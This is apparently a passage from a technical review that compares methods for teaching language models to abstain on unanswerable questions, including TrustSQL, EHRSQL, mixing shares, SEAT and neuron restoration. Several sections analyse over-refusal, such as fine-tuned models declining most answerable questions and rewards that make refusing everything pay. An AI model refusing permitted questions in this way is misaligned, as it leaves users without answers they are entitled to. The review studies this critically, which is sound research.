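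The researchers set that cut-off knowing that a third of the questions were unanswerable. A hospital wouldn't know this share in advance, and the clustering method, which doesn't use it, performed much worse. T5 didn't abstain before fine-tuning, so these results show only that training it to answer every question didn't teach it to abstain, not that such training removes an existing tendency to abstain.

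### Penalties for wrong queries

A wrong query can be worse than none, because the database returns a result that looks authoritative. In an example from *TrustSQL* (Lee, Chay and colleagues, 2024), a user asks for the average attendance capacity of some shows. The database records attendance but not capacity. A system averages the attendance figures and returns 1326.4.

TrustSQL scores each response according to the harm it could do.

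| Response | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Correct query | 1 | – |
| Wrong query | −*c* | −*c* |
| Abstention | 0 | 1 |

The penalty *c* can be 0, 10 or the number of questions in the test. At a penalty of 10, a model needs 91% confidence in its query to break even on a question that is certainly answerable. Any doubt about whether the question is answerable raises this threshold, since abstaining might then earn a point. If there is a 5% chance that the question is unanswerable, the model needs 96% confidence that its query is correct, assuming a correct query exists.

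Half of the test questions are unanswerable, and the training data again contains no unanswerable questions. A system that always abstains scores 50. The researchers tested 14 systems on four sets of questions with a penalty of 10, and only 2 of the 56 scores were above 50. One of these came from a system that wrote a single correct query and abstained on everything else.

A system can score well under a heavy penalty and still be of little use because it answers few questions correctly. On the hospital questions, GPT-3.5 without any means of abstaining wrote correct queries for 82.3% of the answerable questions. The system with the highest score at a penalty of 10 (46.7) added two GPT-4o checks, one before and one after the query, but answered only 16.1% of the answerable questions correctly.

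### Making unanswerable training items

For a 2024 competition, the organisers added unanswerable questions to the training set. *Overview of the EHRSQL 2024 Shared Task on Reliable Text-to-SQL Modeling* (Lee, Kweon et al., 2024) lists 450 among the 5,124 training questions, or 9%. In the test set, 20% of questions were unanswerable, including harder types missing from the training set, such as questions about columns that don't exist. The organisers added the harder types because other researchers had found that simple filters could catch most of the original unanswerable questions.

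The official ranking used a penalty of 10. Because the organisers also published scores for other penalties, readers can calculate exactly how many wrong queries most teams submitted for the 1,167 test questions.

| System | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty of 10 | Wrong queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| LG AI Research & KAIST | 88.2 | 81.3 | 8 |
| PromptMind | 82.6 | 74.9 | 9 |
| ProbGate | 81.9 | 74.2 | 9 |
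| KU-DMIS | 72.1 | 59.2 | 15 |
| Always abstain | 20.0 | 20.0 | 0 |

The winning team, from LG AI Research and KAIST, fine-tuned ChatGPT with pseudo-labelled unanswerable questions. In pseudo-labelling, a model labels new questions and then trains on its own labels, which gives a developer more unanswerable questions without anyone writing them. But this training also reinforces the model's mistakes, such as marking a hard but answerable question as unanswerable.

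The organisers warn that pseudo-labelling at test time works well on a fixed benchmark but may not suit live use. A hospital system can't train on questions staff haven't asked yet. It could label past questions from its logs, though these would help less if staff started asking for new kinds of information.

Other teams came close to the winner without making pseudo-labelled questions. PromptMind ran a query only if three models agreed on it, and ProbGate rejected queries with low probabilities. Each made only one more error than the winner, which answered more questions correctly or abstained correctly more often. Since the teams used different models and methods, the ranking can't show how much the pseudo-labelled questions contributed.

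### Medical question answering

Few studies compare a medical model with the model it started from. Shi, Wang and colleagues report results for models fine-tuned on MedMCQA, but not for the same models before fine-tuning. Sinha and McDonald changed the prompt for radiology questions rather than the training, and the study of knowledge-weighted fine-tuning compared ways of labelling medical questions. EHRSQL comes from a hospital, but its baseline model had never learned to abstain.

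The tool-calling results suggest that a radiology model tuned only on answerable questions might still decline questions unrelated to an X-ray report, such as one about the patient's mortgage, but answer an unanswerable question about the gallbladder by reporting a bile duct stone. A test that used only obviously unrelated questions would miss this problem. RadQA would be a better choice because its questions come from physicians.

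Its 154 unanswerable test questions are enough to detect a moderate loss if both models are tested on the same ones. Suppose the original model declined 20 questions that the fine-tuned model answered, and the fine-tuned model declined 5 that the original answered. Abstention recall would have fallen by about 10 points, and a split this uneven would be very unlikely to arise by chance. Testing a third model, tuned on the same reports but with some unanswerable questions included, would then show whether leaving those questions out caused the loss.

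## Mixing and rehearsal trials: how many unanswerable items are enough?

A share of about 10% unanswerable items worked best in the tool-calling experiments behind *Hammer*. Four other trials tested shares between 0% and 50%, and no single share was best in all of them. The right share depends on how harmful a false abstention is, the reward, the order of the training data, and whether the model can detect what makes a question unanswerable.

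### Unanswerable mathematics problems

Shi, Zhao and Song, who found that reinforcement learning on solvable problems nearly eliminated refusals, also tested the widest range of proportions. They repeated the training with 1%, 10%, 30% and 50% of the problems replaced by unanswerable versions. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote these by altering the originals, for example by deleting a necessary condition or making it vague. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 300 and accepted 87%. Some of the rejected problems may still have had solutions, in which case training rewarded the model for refusing to answer a solvable problem.

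The table shows average refusal rates on the three sets of unanswerable questions.

| Model | 0% and 1% | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | under 20% | 80% | 95% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 10–20% | over 80% | over 80% | over 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 20–25% | 75% | – | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (base) | 15% | 15% | 90% | 95% |

Most of these figures are approximate and come from the researchers' descriptions of their training curves. The rates at 0% are lower in their main results, where they are 6% or less.

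Mixing in 1% unanswerable problems had little effect. Mixing in 10% was enough to teach the three larger models to refuse, but the 1.5B model needed 30%. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning can only reward refusals that the model produces. Suppose a model refuses one in 100 unanswerable problems by chance, and each update uses 1,000 responses. It would then earn an average of one reward for refusing per update with 10% unanswerable problems, and three with 30%. The instruct models learned to refuse within about 50 steps, while the 7B base model took 100 to 150, so a longer run might have helped the 1.5B model as much as the larger share did.

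Accuracy fell further as the share of unanswerable problems grew. At 10%, average accuracy on five sets of answerable mathematics problems fell by 2 to 4 points in every model. At 50%, it fell from about 55% to 45% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% in Llama, though Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct stayed between 50% and 53%. The unanswerable problems replaced solvable ones, so the models also had fewer solvable problems to learn from.

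The reward gives another reason for the cost. Suppose the model thinks a problem is unanswerable with probability *u*, and that it would solve the problem with probability *p* if a solution exists. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer or a justified refusal and 0 for anything else, refusing earns *u* on average and answering earns (1 − *u*)*p*. Refusing therefore pays when

*p* < *u* / (1 − *u*).

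A model that can't tell sound problems from faulty ones can only set *u* to the share of unanswerable problems in the training data.

| Share of unanswerable problems | Refusing pays if the chance of solving is below |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 30% | 43% |
| 50% | 100% |

At 50%, such a model should refuse everything. Real models can spot many of the flaws, so they will refuse fewer sound problems, but a larger share of flawed problems still makes refusing a hard problem more worthwhile. The paper doesn't report how often the models refused answerable problems, so it is unclear how much of the lost accuracy came from refusals rather than wrong answers.

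### Did mathematics problems teach abstention on facts?

Refusals rose even on SelfAware, whose questions are not mathematical. With 10% unanswerable mathematics problems in training, they went from 1% to 94% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 9% to 99% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Shi, Zhao and Song conclude that the models had learned to reason about the limits of their own knowledge.

Their test can't establish this, because they didn't check for false abstention on factual questions. SelfAware also contains more than 2,000 answerable questions, but the researchers used only the 1,032 unanswerable ones, and all five of their answerable test sets contained only math problems. A model that said "I don't know" to every question outside mathematics would have scored 100%.

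There is some reason to suspect this happened. Both models refused SelfAware's questions more often than unanswerable mathematics problems, the only kind they were trained to refuse. Qwen2.5-7B refused 94% of the SelfAware questions, compared with 73% and 81% on the two mathematics sets. SelfAware's questions may be easier to recognise as unanswerable. One, for example, asks where all aliens are located. But every problem that earned a reward for an answer was mathematical, so refusing everything else would never have reduced the model's reward in training. Testing on both SelfAware's answerable and unanswerable questions can expose this problem, as it did for the R-Tuning model that marked answerable questions more often than unanswerable ones.

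The evidence for transfer within mathematics is much stronger. Qwen2.5-7B refused 81% of the human-labelled unanswerable problems in UMWP and still solved 88% of the answerable problems in GSM8K, both at school level. It therefore refused at most 12% of the GSM8K problems, so it was clearly distinguishing between the two kinds. Running the same models on SelfAware's answerable questions would show whether they can also distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions about facts.

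### Banking questions with insufficient documents

In *FinRAG-12B*, Katerenchuk, Duboue and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the instruct version of Gemma 3 12B to answer bank customers' questions from retrieved passages. They used 98,648 examples. In 17,795 of these, the passages are on the right topic but don't contain the answer, and the target is "I don't know". They tried shares of unanswerable examples from 10% to 30% in steps of 2 points and found that 22% worked best. Above 26%, the model refused too many answerable questions. They don't give the scores for each share, so 20% or 24% may have been nearly as good.

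A developer who copies the 22% figure should know that it is the ratio of the 17,795 unanswerable examples to all the other examples, and that these examples make up 18% of the whole dataset. The researchers also trained the model in two stages and used the unanswerable examples only in the second, where they made up 46% of the data.

The order had a very large effect. The researchers report refusals as percentages of 258 test questions, which convert to the counts below.

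| Fine-tuning data | Refusals | Correct refusals | Wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 11 | – | – |
| External data only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Internal data only | 45 | 24 | 21 |
| All data mixed together | 120 | 47 | 73 |
| All data in two stages | 34 | 19 | 15 |

The last two models were trained on the same examples, so the overall share was 18% for both. But the one trained on all the data mixed together refused 47% of the test questions, while the one trained in stages refused 13%.

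The counts also show that the staged model still missed most unanswerable questions. The test set must contain at least 47 of them, because the model trained on the mixture correctly refused that many. The staged model refused only 19, so it answered at least 60% of the unanswerable questions. The researchers describe GPT-4.1's refusal rate of 20.2% as too high, but a perfect model would have refused at least 18% of these questions. (GPT-4.1's lower score on answerable questions does suggest that many of its refusals were wrong.)

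The first two rows are weak evidence that fine-tuning removes abstention. The original model refused 11 questions, and after fine-tuning on the external data, which didn't include the 17,795 unanswerable examples, it refused one. These numbers are small, and there is no count of how many of the 11 refusals were correct.

### Questions about a missing person

In *Omni-Persona* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a model receives profiles of four people, each with a photograph, a voice recording and some text. It then has to answer a question about the person in a new photograph, voice clip or description. In 359 of the 750 test questions, that person is not among the four, so the model should abstain.

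The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Omni-3B with reinforcement learning on mixtures with different shares of unanswerable items. With none, the model abstained on 0.6% of questions about missing people and answered 43.0% of the others correctly. When half the items were unanswerable, it abstained on 63.0% of the questions about missing people but answered only 24.3% of the others correctly.

They prefer six unanswerable items for every ten answerable ones and call this a relatively small amount, but it is 37.5% of the data. It was still too little to preserve the model's original abstention rate, which fell from 39.6% to 26.7% on questions about missing people. Three other models trained in the same way also abstained less than before. Training with 37.5% gave more correct answers than an even split but also many more made-up ones, so which is better depends on the aim.

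The reward mattered at least as much as the share of unanswerable items. The researchers kept that share at 37.5% and varied how they rewarded Qwen2.5-Omni-3B. Halving the reward for a correct abstention and doubling the penalty for an unsupported answer reduced abstention recall to 8.4%. Removing the part of the reward for picking out the right profile instead raised recall to 61.3%, but the model then also declined 39.1% of answerable questions. Supervised fine-tuning on 10,000 examples with the same share barely changed the model's recall, from 39.6% to 40.1%.

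### The same question with and without enough evidence

In most of these datasets, the answerable and unanswerable questions are different, so a model might learn to tell them apart by style. Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA*, avoided this by using each question in both answerable and unanswerable items. They took 2,400 questions that require several facts and wrote four contexts for each. The first is unrelated or only weakly related, the second has some of the necessary facts, the third has all of them, and the fourth adds extra material. The target is to abstain on the first two and answer on the last two, so half the items are unanswerable.

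Their method also adds a penalty to the usual loss. For each context, it compares how strongly the model favours the start of the correct answer over abstaining:

*s* = ln *P*(answer) − ln *P*(abstain).

If *s*₁ is the score when a fact is missing and *s*₂ the score when the evidence is just sufficient, the penalty is

max(0, *s*₁ + *m*) + max(0, *m* − *s*₂).

This is zero only if the model favours abstaining by a margin of at least *m* before the missing fact appears and favours answering by at least *m* afterwards.

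The researchers trained one copy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct in this way and another only on the contexts with enough evidence. On a separate set of unanswerable questions, the first copy gave unsupported answers 9.5% of the time and the second 77.8%. This is strong evidence that training only on answerable questions fails to teach a model to abstain. The results don't include the original model, so they can't show whether such training also removes an existing tendency to abstain.

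The copy with the lower error rate also abstained on 23.4% of answerable questions, compared with 0% for the copy trained only on answers. It answered 45.9% of answerable questions exactly correctly, down from 54.6%. Since correct answers fell by about 9 points while abstentions rose by 23, most of the answers the model withheld would probably have been wrong or inexact.

Most of the improvement seems to have come from including contexts with missing facts, and the penalty itself seems to have added little. A simpler method used the same four contexts and trained the model to output a special rejection token when evidence was missing. It gave 10.1% unsupported answers and 23.6% false abstention. With one model and one training run, the differences between the two methods are too small to matter.

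### Comparing the shares

The table lists the trials. A dash marks a figure missing from the published text and tables. The mathematics figures are averages over the mathematics test sets, excluding SelfAware.

| Task and model | Unanswerable share | Unanswerable questions not declined | Answerable questions declined | Answerable questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 99% | – | 53% |
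| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 10% | 23% | – | 50% |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 100% | – | 49% |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 10% | 98% | – | 47% |
| Banking, Gemma 3 12B, two stages | 18% | at least 60% | at least 7% | – |
| Banking, Gemma 3 12B, mixed together | 18% | – | at least 35% | – |
| Profiles, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | original model | 60.4% | 25.1% | 34.0% |
| Profiles, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 0% | 99.4% | – | 43.0% |
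| Profiles, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 37.5% | 73.3% | 15.3% | 40.9% |
| Profiles, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 50% | 37.0% | – | 24.3% |
| Several facts, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0% | 77.8% | 0% | 54.6% |
| Several facts, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 50% | 9.5% | 23.4% | 45.9% |

For the questions that need several facts, "not declined" means the model gave an answer the context didn't support. The copy trained only on answers never abstained on insufficient contexts elsewhere in the study, so we would expect its rate here to be 100% rather than 78%. The judge probably found support for the other 22% of answers, which suggests some of these questions were answerable.

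In every trial that tested more than one share of unanswerable items, adding them reduced both bad answers and correct ones. But no single share works in every setting. Qwen2.5-7B, trained with 10% unanswerable items, missed 19% of the faulty problems in one mathematics set and 27% in the other, while Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, trained with 37.5%, missed 73% of the questions about absent people.

One reason may be that unanswerable questions are easier to detect in some tasks than in others. A model can often find a missing condition in a mathematics problem by trying to solve it. But a model that can't tell whether two recordings are of the same person can't tell whether the speaker is missing either. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B correctly answered only 18% of the answerable voice-matching questions before training and 28% afterwards. Adding more unanswerable items can make such a model more cautious, but won't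 necessarily help it abstain on the right questions.

### Rehearsal with the same aim and different results

Developers can also mix in data to preserve a model's existing tendency to abstain, a method called rehearsal or replay. Two groups tried it on fine-tuned instruct models and seem to have got opposite results.

*SEAT* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), the revised version of *Don't Make It Up*, reports tests of replay in models being taught about invented contracts (PISTOL), invented authors (TOFU) and recent news (RWD). The scores are the share of responses to questions about imaginary things that human judges accepted as proper abstentions.

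| New facts | Llama3-8B, no replay | Llama3-8B, replay | Qwen2.5-7B, no replay | Qwen2.5-7B, replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PISTOL | 0 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.64 |
| TOFU | 0 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.73 |
| RWD | 0 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.78 |

Replay restored much of the abstention, and the models still learned at least 99% of the new material. But it didn't always restore abstention on other unknown facts. When asked whose death Kevin Farrell announced on April 21, 2025, the original Llama model said it had no information. The version trained on PISTOL with replay answered "Randy Castillo", although the correct answer was Pope Francis. The researchers note that every method except their own did worse on unseen contracts and authors than on the main test, whose questions contain clues such as the word "imaginary".

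Shi, Wang and colleagues mixed "I don't know" data into the training of models tuned on ordinary questions, with much less encouraging results. F1 rose, but the models refused unanswerable questions only 1 to 13 percentage points more often than answerable ones.

The two results may differ less than they seem to, because the groups measured different things. All the questions in Shen and colleagues' main test call for abstention, so a model that declined everything could get a perfect score. The researchers checked that their own method preserved the model's recall of well-known facts, but they don't report this check for replay. Their replay models could have been nearly as indiscriminate as the model from Shi, Wang and colleagues that refused almost every question in FalseQA.

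The strict scoring rule used by Shen and colleagues' judges also affects the comparison, because it required responses to refer to the subject of the question. A model that gave the same stock refusal to everything would have scored badly with these judges, but its F1 on FalseQA would still have been about 67. The replay models must have learned to refuse in fuller sentences.

The training data could also produce a real difference. Suppose a developer mixes answerable general-knowledge questions with odd-sounding questions whose target response is always "I don't know." The model can fit this data by learning to tell the two collections apart, without judging whether a question has an answer. FalseQA's answerable questions are worded like its unanswerable ones, so a model that learned this shortcut might refuse both.

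Sato and colleagues used the same questions with both targets, which makes that shortcut useless. Their model abstained on 93.4% of contexts with missing evidence and did not favour answering on 16.7% of contexts with just enough evidence, a difference of 77 points. The test was easier because it had the same format as the training data, but the model still had to use the evidence.

### Better discrimination or more caution

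A model that abstains more after training may have become better at recognising questions it can't answer, or it may have become more cautious about all questions. *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested for this difference using the Minecraft Wiki, which covers a video game that often gains new features.

The benchmark has 700 answerable questions and 300 unanswerable ones. The unanswerable questions are about features from wiki pages created after March 31, 2025, while the models could search only older pages. For example, one asks how many armour points copper horse armour provides, but the older pages cover only leather, iron, gold and diamond versions. A response counts as a correct abstention if it says that the information is missing. Claiming that copper horse armour doesn't exist counts as a failure, because the older pages don't show that.

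The researchers tested three models that other groups had fine-tuned to abstain, all based on Qwen2.5 instruct models. Two of them, Trust-Align 3B and 7B, had learned to answer only from the supplied documents by training on pairs of better and worse responses. The third was the 3-billion-parameter model from *Abstain-R1*. Each model received five retrieved passages with every question.

A measure from signal detection theory helps to separate discrimination from caution. Suppose a model gives each question an internal score for how doubtful it seems and abstains whenever the score is above a threshold. If the scores for answerable and unanswerable questions follow normal distributions with the same spread, the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is

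*d*′ = Φ⁻¹(abstention recall) − Φ⁻¹(false abstention),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into the corresponding value on a standard normal curve. Lowering the threshold raises both rates but leaves *d*′ the same. A higher *d*′ means that the model separates the two kinds of question better.

The last two columns below are calculated from the published rates. False abstention for the two original models with the ordinary prompt is estimated from their accuracy with and without abstentions.

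| Model | Abstention recall | False abstention | Refusal difference | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 35.7% | 2% | +33 | 1.6 |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 56.4% | +33 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 57.0% | 4% | +53 | 1.9 |
| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7% | 57.3% | +32 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with Abstain-R1's prompt | 75.7% | 24.1% | +52 | 1.4 |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 87.7% | 26.9% | +61 | 1.8 |

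The Trust-Align models abstained far more than the models they started from, but were worse at distinguishing unanswerable questions from answerable ones. If the only change to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct had been a lower threshold for abstaining, set to match Trust-Align 3B's recall on unanswerable questions, it would be expected to decline about 36% of answerable questions. Trust-Align 3B declined 56%. The answerable questions it declined were only slightly harder than average, since the original model scored 43.2% on them and 49.1% on all answerable questions.

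Abstain-R1 did better, though its prompt accounts for much of the change. The prompt alone raised the original model's recall from 35.7% to 75.7%. Training added 12 points of recall and only 3 points of false abstention, so it seems to have made the model a little better at telling unanswerable questions from answerable ones.

Thakur and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning for abstention moves models along a trade-off rather than beyond it. However, they drew their trade-off line from the best results among 40 other configurations, many of which used much larger models. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct started well below that line, so reaching it could still be an improvement for a small model. Comparing each model with its own starting point is fairer, and by that standard the training made discrimination worse in two cases and slightly better in one.

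None of the three models was tested in the setting it was trained for. Abstain-R1 was trained without retrieved passages, and Trust-Align was trained to abstain whenever the documents lacked the answer, even if the model could answer without them. That rule can't explain most of Trust-Align's false abstentions, though. The search returned the source passage for 91% of answerable questions, so strictly following the rule should have caused false abstentions on at most about 9% of them.

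In the trial with missing people, the same calculation gives Qwen2.5-Omni-3B a *d*′ of 0.4 both before reinforcement learning and after training with 37.5% unanswerable items. Training made the model more willing to answer but no better at telling when the person was absent. When training used the same share of unanswerable items but penalized false abstentions and unsupported answers equally, *d*′ was 0.7, but the model answered fewer questions correctly than before training.

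Better evidence helped much more than these kinds of training. Across the 40 configurations, giving models five retrieved passages raised average abstention recall from 17.1% to 56.4% and reduced average false abstention from 9.4% to 2.7%. Based on these averages, *d*′ rose from about 0.4 to 2.1. The passages didn't contain the answers to the unanswerable questions, but they made it easier for the models to detect that information was missing.

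## Protecting or restoring abstention with little or no extra data

Developers who have no unanswerable questions to train on can use the original model as a guide, since it already abstains on some questions. They can keep the new model close to the original during fine-tuning, or restore parts of the original afterwards.

### Training on copies with invented names

Shen and colleagues designed SEAT for developers who want to add new facts to an instruct model. It updates a random fifth of the parameters and leaves the rest unchanged. It also copies each training question, replacing the subject with an invented one. The first question below comes from their news dataset, and the name in the second is made up for illustration.

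| Question | What training encourages |
|---|---|
| Who did Steve Witkoff meet in Moscow on April 11, 2025? | The answer in the dataset, "Vladimir Putin" |
| Who did Darven Kolstead meet in Moscow on April 11, 2025? | Whatever the original model would say, probably that it has no information about this |

The loss has a term for each kind of question:

*L* = *L*_task + *γ* KL(*p*_original ‖ *p*_tuned)

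*L*_task is the usual SFT loss on the real questions. The KL divergence, calculated on the renamed copies, measures how far the tuned model's token probabilities have moved from the original model's. The researchers set the weight *γ* to 1.

They describe SEAT as needing no alignment data, and it's true that nobody has to collect any. But a renamed copy is in effect an unanswerable question whose target comes from the original model. SEAT therefore produces closely matched pairs of questions, one to answer and one to decline, much as Sato and colleagues did by changing the evidence.

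On the 187 questions about imaginary things, human judges accepted 95% to 100% of SEAT's responses as proper abstentions, across two models and three datasets. The highest score with replay was 0.81. Elastic weight consolidation, an older method that penalises changes to the parameters most important for abstention, never scored above 0.15. Models trained with SEAT still learned at least 98.7% of the new material.

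Llama's results after training on the invented contracts show what each part of SEAT contributes.

| Parameters updated | Penalty on renamed copies | Judged abstention |
|---|---|---|
| All | No | 0 |
| All | Yes | 0.63 |
| Random 20% | No | 0.81 |
| Random 20% | Yes | 0.95 |

Freezing parameters did as well as replay on this test, without any extra data. Choosing which parameters to freeze by their importance for abstention raised the score from 0.81 to 0.91, but it made no difference once the renamed copies were added. The published ablations don't apply the same penalty to the unchanged questions, so they don't isolate the effect of the invented names.

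The test favours SEAT somewhat, because its training copies and the test questions both contain invented names. Models trained on contracts and tested on invented authors, or the reverse, also scored between 0.91 and 0.96, but those names are invented too. The only evidence for real people and events is a published example in which the model declined to say whose death Kevin Farrell had announced. The judges may also have been lenient, since they apparently accepted a response that began "Based on standard business practices" and went on to say which company would choose the shipping method.

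Shen and colleagues checked for false abstention mainly on easy questions. SEAT's models correctly answered 99.1% of questions about well-known facts. TriviaQA is a harder test, and Llama's accuracy on it rose from 51.0% to 57.6% after SEAT training on contracts, which would be unlikely if the model had started refusing obscure trivia. Neither result measures the false abstention rate on new, answerable questions from the specialist field, which is what a developer would most want to know.

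SEAT also assumes that changing the name makes a question unanswerable. But changing Maria's name in a school mathematics problem about how many apples she has left doesn't change the answer. The penalty would then hold the model to its old answer on a problem it is being trained to solve. The same would happen with a question about a contract if the contract is in the prompt and the new name replaces the old one throughout.

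### Returning neurons to their earlier values

Shi and colleagues repair a model after fine-tuning. Their method, honesty-critical neurons restoration, rests on their view that a fine-tuned model still recognises what it doesn't know but has stopped saying so. It works as follows:

1. Take 128 examples of when to say "I don't know" and 128 from the specialist task. For each neuron, calculate its importance for each set, *s*_honesty and *s*_task, as the average squared gradient of the loss.
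2. Rank the neurons by *s*_honesty × ln(*s*_honesty/*s*_task) and keep the top half in each layer. A neuron with importance 4 for honesty and 1 for the task scores about 5.5, while one with importance 4 for both scores 0.
3. Measure how far fine-tuning moved these neurons and keep only those in the 40% of layers where they moved most. That leaves half of 40%, or 20%, of the parameters.
4. Return these neurons to their original values.
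5. Adjust them slightly so that each layer's output on the honesty examples stays close to the original model's. This is necessary because fine-tuning changed all the neurons together, and the restored ones no longer fit the rest.

The repair uses only 128 honesty examples, takes about 4 minutes on one GPU, and involves no further training. The alternatives the researchers tested used 3,000 to 9,000 examples and took 9 to 43 minutes. The honesty examples still have to match what the particular model knows, so someone has to test the model to build them.

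The researchers say their method recovers 33.25% of the lost honesty, but the earlier calculation showed that this figure probably isn't the share of the loss that was recovered. For the model tuned on HotpotQA, converting the published scores into refusal rates gives a less favourable result.

| Test set | Abstention recall before repair | False abstention before repair | Abstention recall after repair | False abstention after repair |
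|---|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | 50% | 26% | 89% | 71% |
| NEC | 24% | 10% | 82% | 46% |
| RefuNQ | 20% | 3% | 79% | 41% |

The repaired model declined 71% of FalseQA's answerable questions. On FalseQA and RefuNQ, *d*′ hardly changed (from 0.6 to 0.7 and from 1.1 to 1.0), so the repair mostly made the model decline more questions of both kinds, answerable and unanswerable. On NEC, *d*′ improved from 0.6 to 1.0. The refusal difference also rose by 12 points on KUQ and 9 on SelfAware. The model tuned on MedMCQA showed a similar pattern, with false abstention between 31% and 59% on the three sets in the table.

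Accuracy on HotpotQA itself barely changed, from 30.65% to 30.30%, so the extra refusals fell mainly on questions outside the training task. That may be acceptable for a narrow product, but it could be a serious problem for a general assistant. Thakur and colleagues found that Trust-Align 3B, which also declined more than half of the answerable questions, got only 22.7% of them right, less than half as many as the model it started from.

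The ablations show how much the choice of neurons matters. The figures are refusal differences averaged over five test sets.

| Repair | After HotpotQA | After MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | +31.1 | +34.6 |
| Random neurons restored, no adjustment | +23.0 | +35.1 |
| Random neurons restored and adjusted | +36.3 | +40.4 |
| Selected neurons restored, no adjustment | +33.1 | +41.8 |
| Selected neurons restored and adjusted | +42.6 | +46.2 |

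Using random neurons with the adjustment gave about half of the full gain. The selected neurons therefore seem to matter, but so does pulling a fifth of the model back towards its original behaviour on the honesty examples.

### Self-distillation

In self-distillation, a model learns partly from its own output distribution, which acts as a teacher. Kaplan and colleagues trained a model for one pass on facts it already knew, froze a copy of it, and then continued training on known and unknown facts with the loss

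*L* = *L*_task + *λ* KL(*p*_teacher ‖ *p*_tuned).

This loss resembles SEAT's, but it applies the penalty to the training questions themselves. The model can still learn new answers as long as the penalty is weaker than the training signal from the task. In the main experiment, it learned almost as many new facts as with ordinary fine-tuning.

Self-distillation prevented most of the loss of well-known facts and also protected facts that the model only partly knew. In two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy on the partly known facts by 18 or 19 points, and self-distillation prevented about 90% of that drop. Penalising changes to the parameters instead of the outputs worked much less well. A developer who doesn't need the model to learn new facts could update only the attention layers. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this kept accuracy on known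 facts at 93%, compared with 78% after ordinary fine-tuning, but the model learned only 1% of the unknown facts.

All of these results are about retained facts. Kaplan and colleagues didn't test abstention, and there are reasons to doubt that their method would preserve it. Their teacher had already spent one pass on data in which every question has an answer, and the method wouldn't restore any abstention lost in that pass. The penalty also doesn't cover questions outside the training set, where a specialist model most needs to abstain. *PRISM*, which softens training on weakly supported facts, also measures only factual accuracy.

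Other versions show the teacher the correct response. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026), the student is given only the question, and the teacher is the same model given the question and an expert's response. The student writes a response, and training moves its token probabilities towards the teacher's. The aim was to learn new skills and facts while keeping earlier abilities. On a tool-calling task, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the examples without the expert's response and all of them with it. The teacher also stayed closer to the original model (a KL divergence of 0.68) than a model trained by ordinary SFT did (1.26).

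A teacher model that is given the answer has no reason to express uncertainty, and the student model may learn to sound just as certain. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured this by asking models to state their confidence after each answer. The table gives Qwen3-8B's results on science questions.

| Training | Accuracy | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
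| None | 31.0% | 89.7% |
| Self-distillation | 49.1% | 97.2% |
| Self-distillation with corrected confidence | 50.0% | 38.2% |

Self-distillation made the model more confident, but accuracy rose by more, so the gap between them shrank from 59 points to 48. Most of the overconfidence therefore existed before self-distillation. To correct it, the researchers sampled several of the model's answers to each training question and replaced its stated confidence with the share that were right. The resulting model was somewhat underconfident but just as accurate. A developer could have it decline to answer whenever its stated confidence falls below a threshold, though this would need testing on unanswerable questions.

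Showing the teacher a solution can also remove expressions of doubt from the reasoning. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, counted how often ten words, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check", appeared in a reasoning model's responses to 100 mathematics problems. The average fell from 182.5 per response to 8.8 when the prompt included the full solution. The responses were also much shorter, but the count per 1,000 tokens still fell by about two-thirds.

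The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct responses written with the solution in view. Its score on the 2024 AIME competition fell from 54.8% to 20.2%, whereas training on 800 correct responses written without the solution lowered it only to 51.0%. Words like "maybe" aren't abstentions, since a model can express doubt and still give a definite answer. But a model that has stopped checking its work may be less likely to notice that a problem lacks a necessary condition. The review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) attributes the harm to what the teacher is shown, not to self-distillation itself. Kaplan and colleagues' teacher sees no solution, so their version should avoid this harm.

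The strength of the penalty is also hard to choose. When *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, An and colleagues, 2026) taught models recent news, a KL penalty towards the original model with a weight of 0.3 or more substantially reduced how much Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct learned. Kaplan and colleagues used a weight of 1 with little reduction in learning, perhaps because their teacher had already learned the task's format.

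Zhu and colleagues also tested their own method, in which the teacher sees the correct response and the student learns from the teacher's probabilities at each token in that response. They used TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model avoids repeating common misconceptions, but they didn't test abstention.

| Model | Original TruthfulQA score | After ordinary SFT on news | After their method on news |
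|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 58.6% | 36.8% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 53.5% | 36.5% | 36.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 54.5% | 38.5% | 40.2% |

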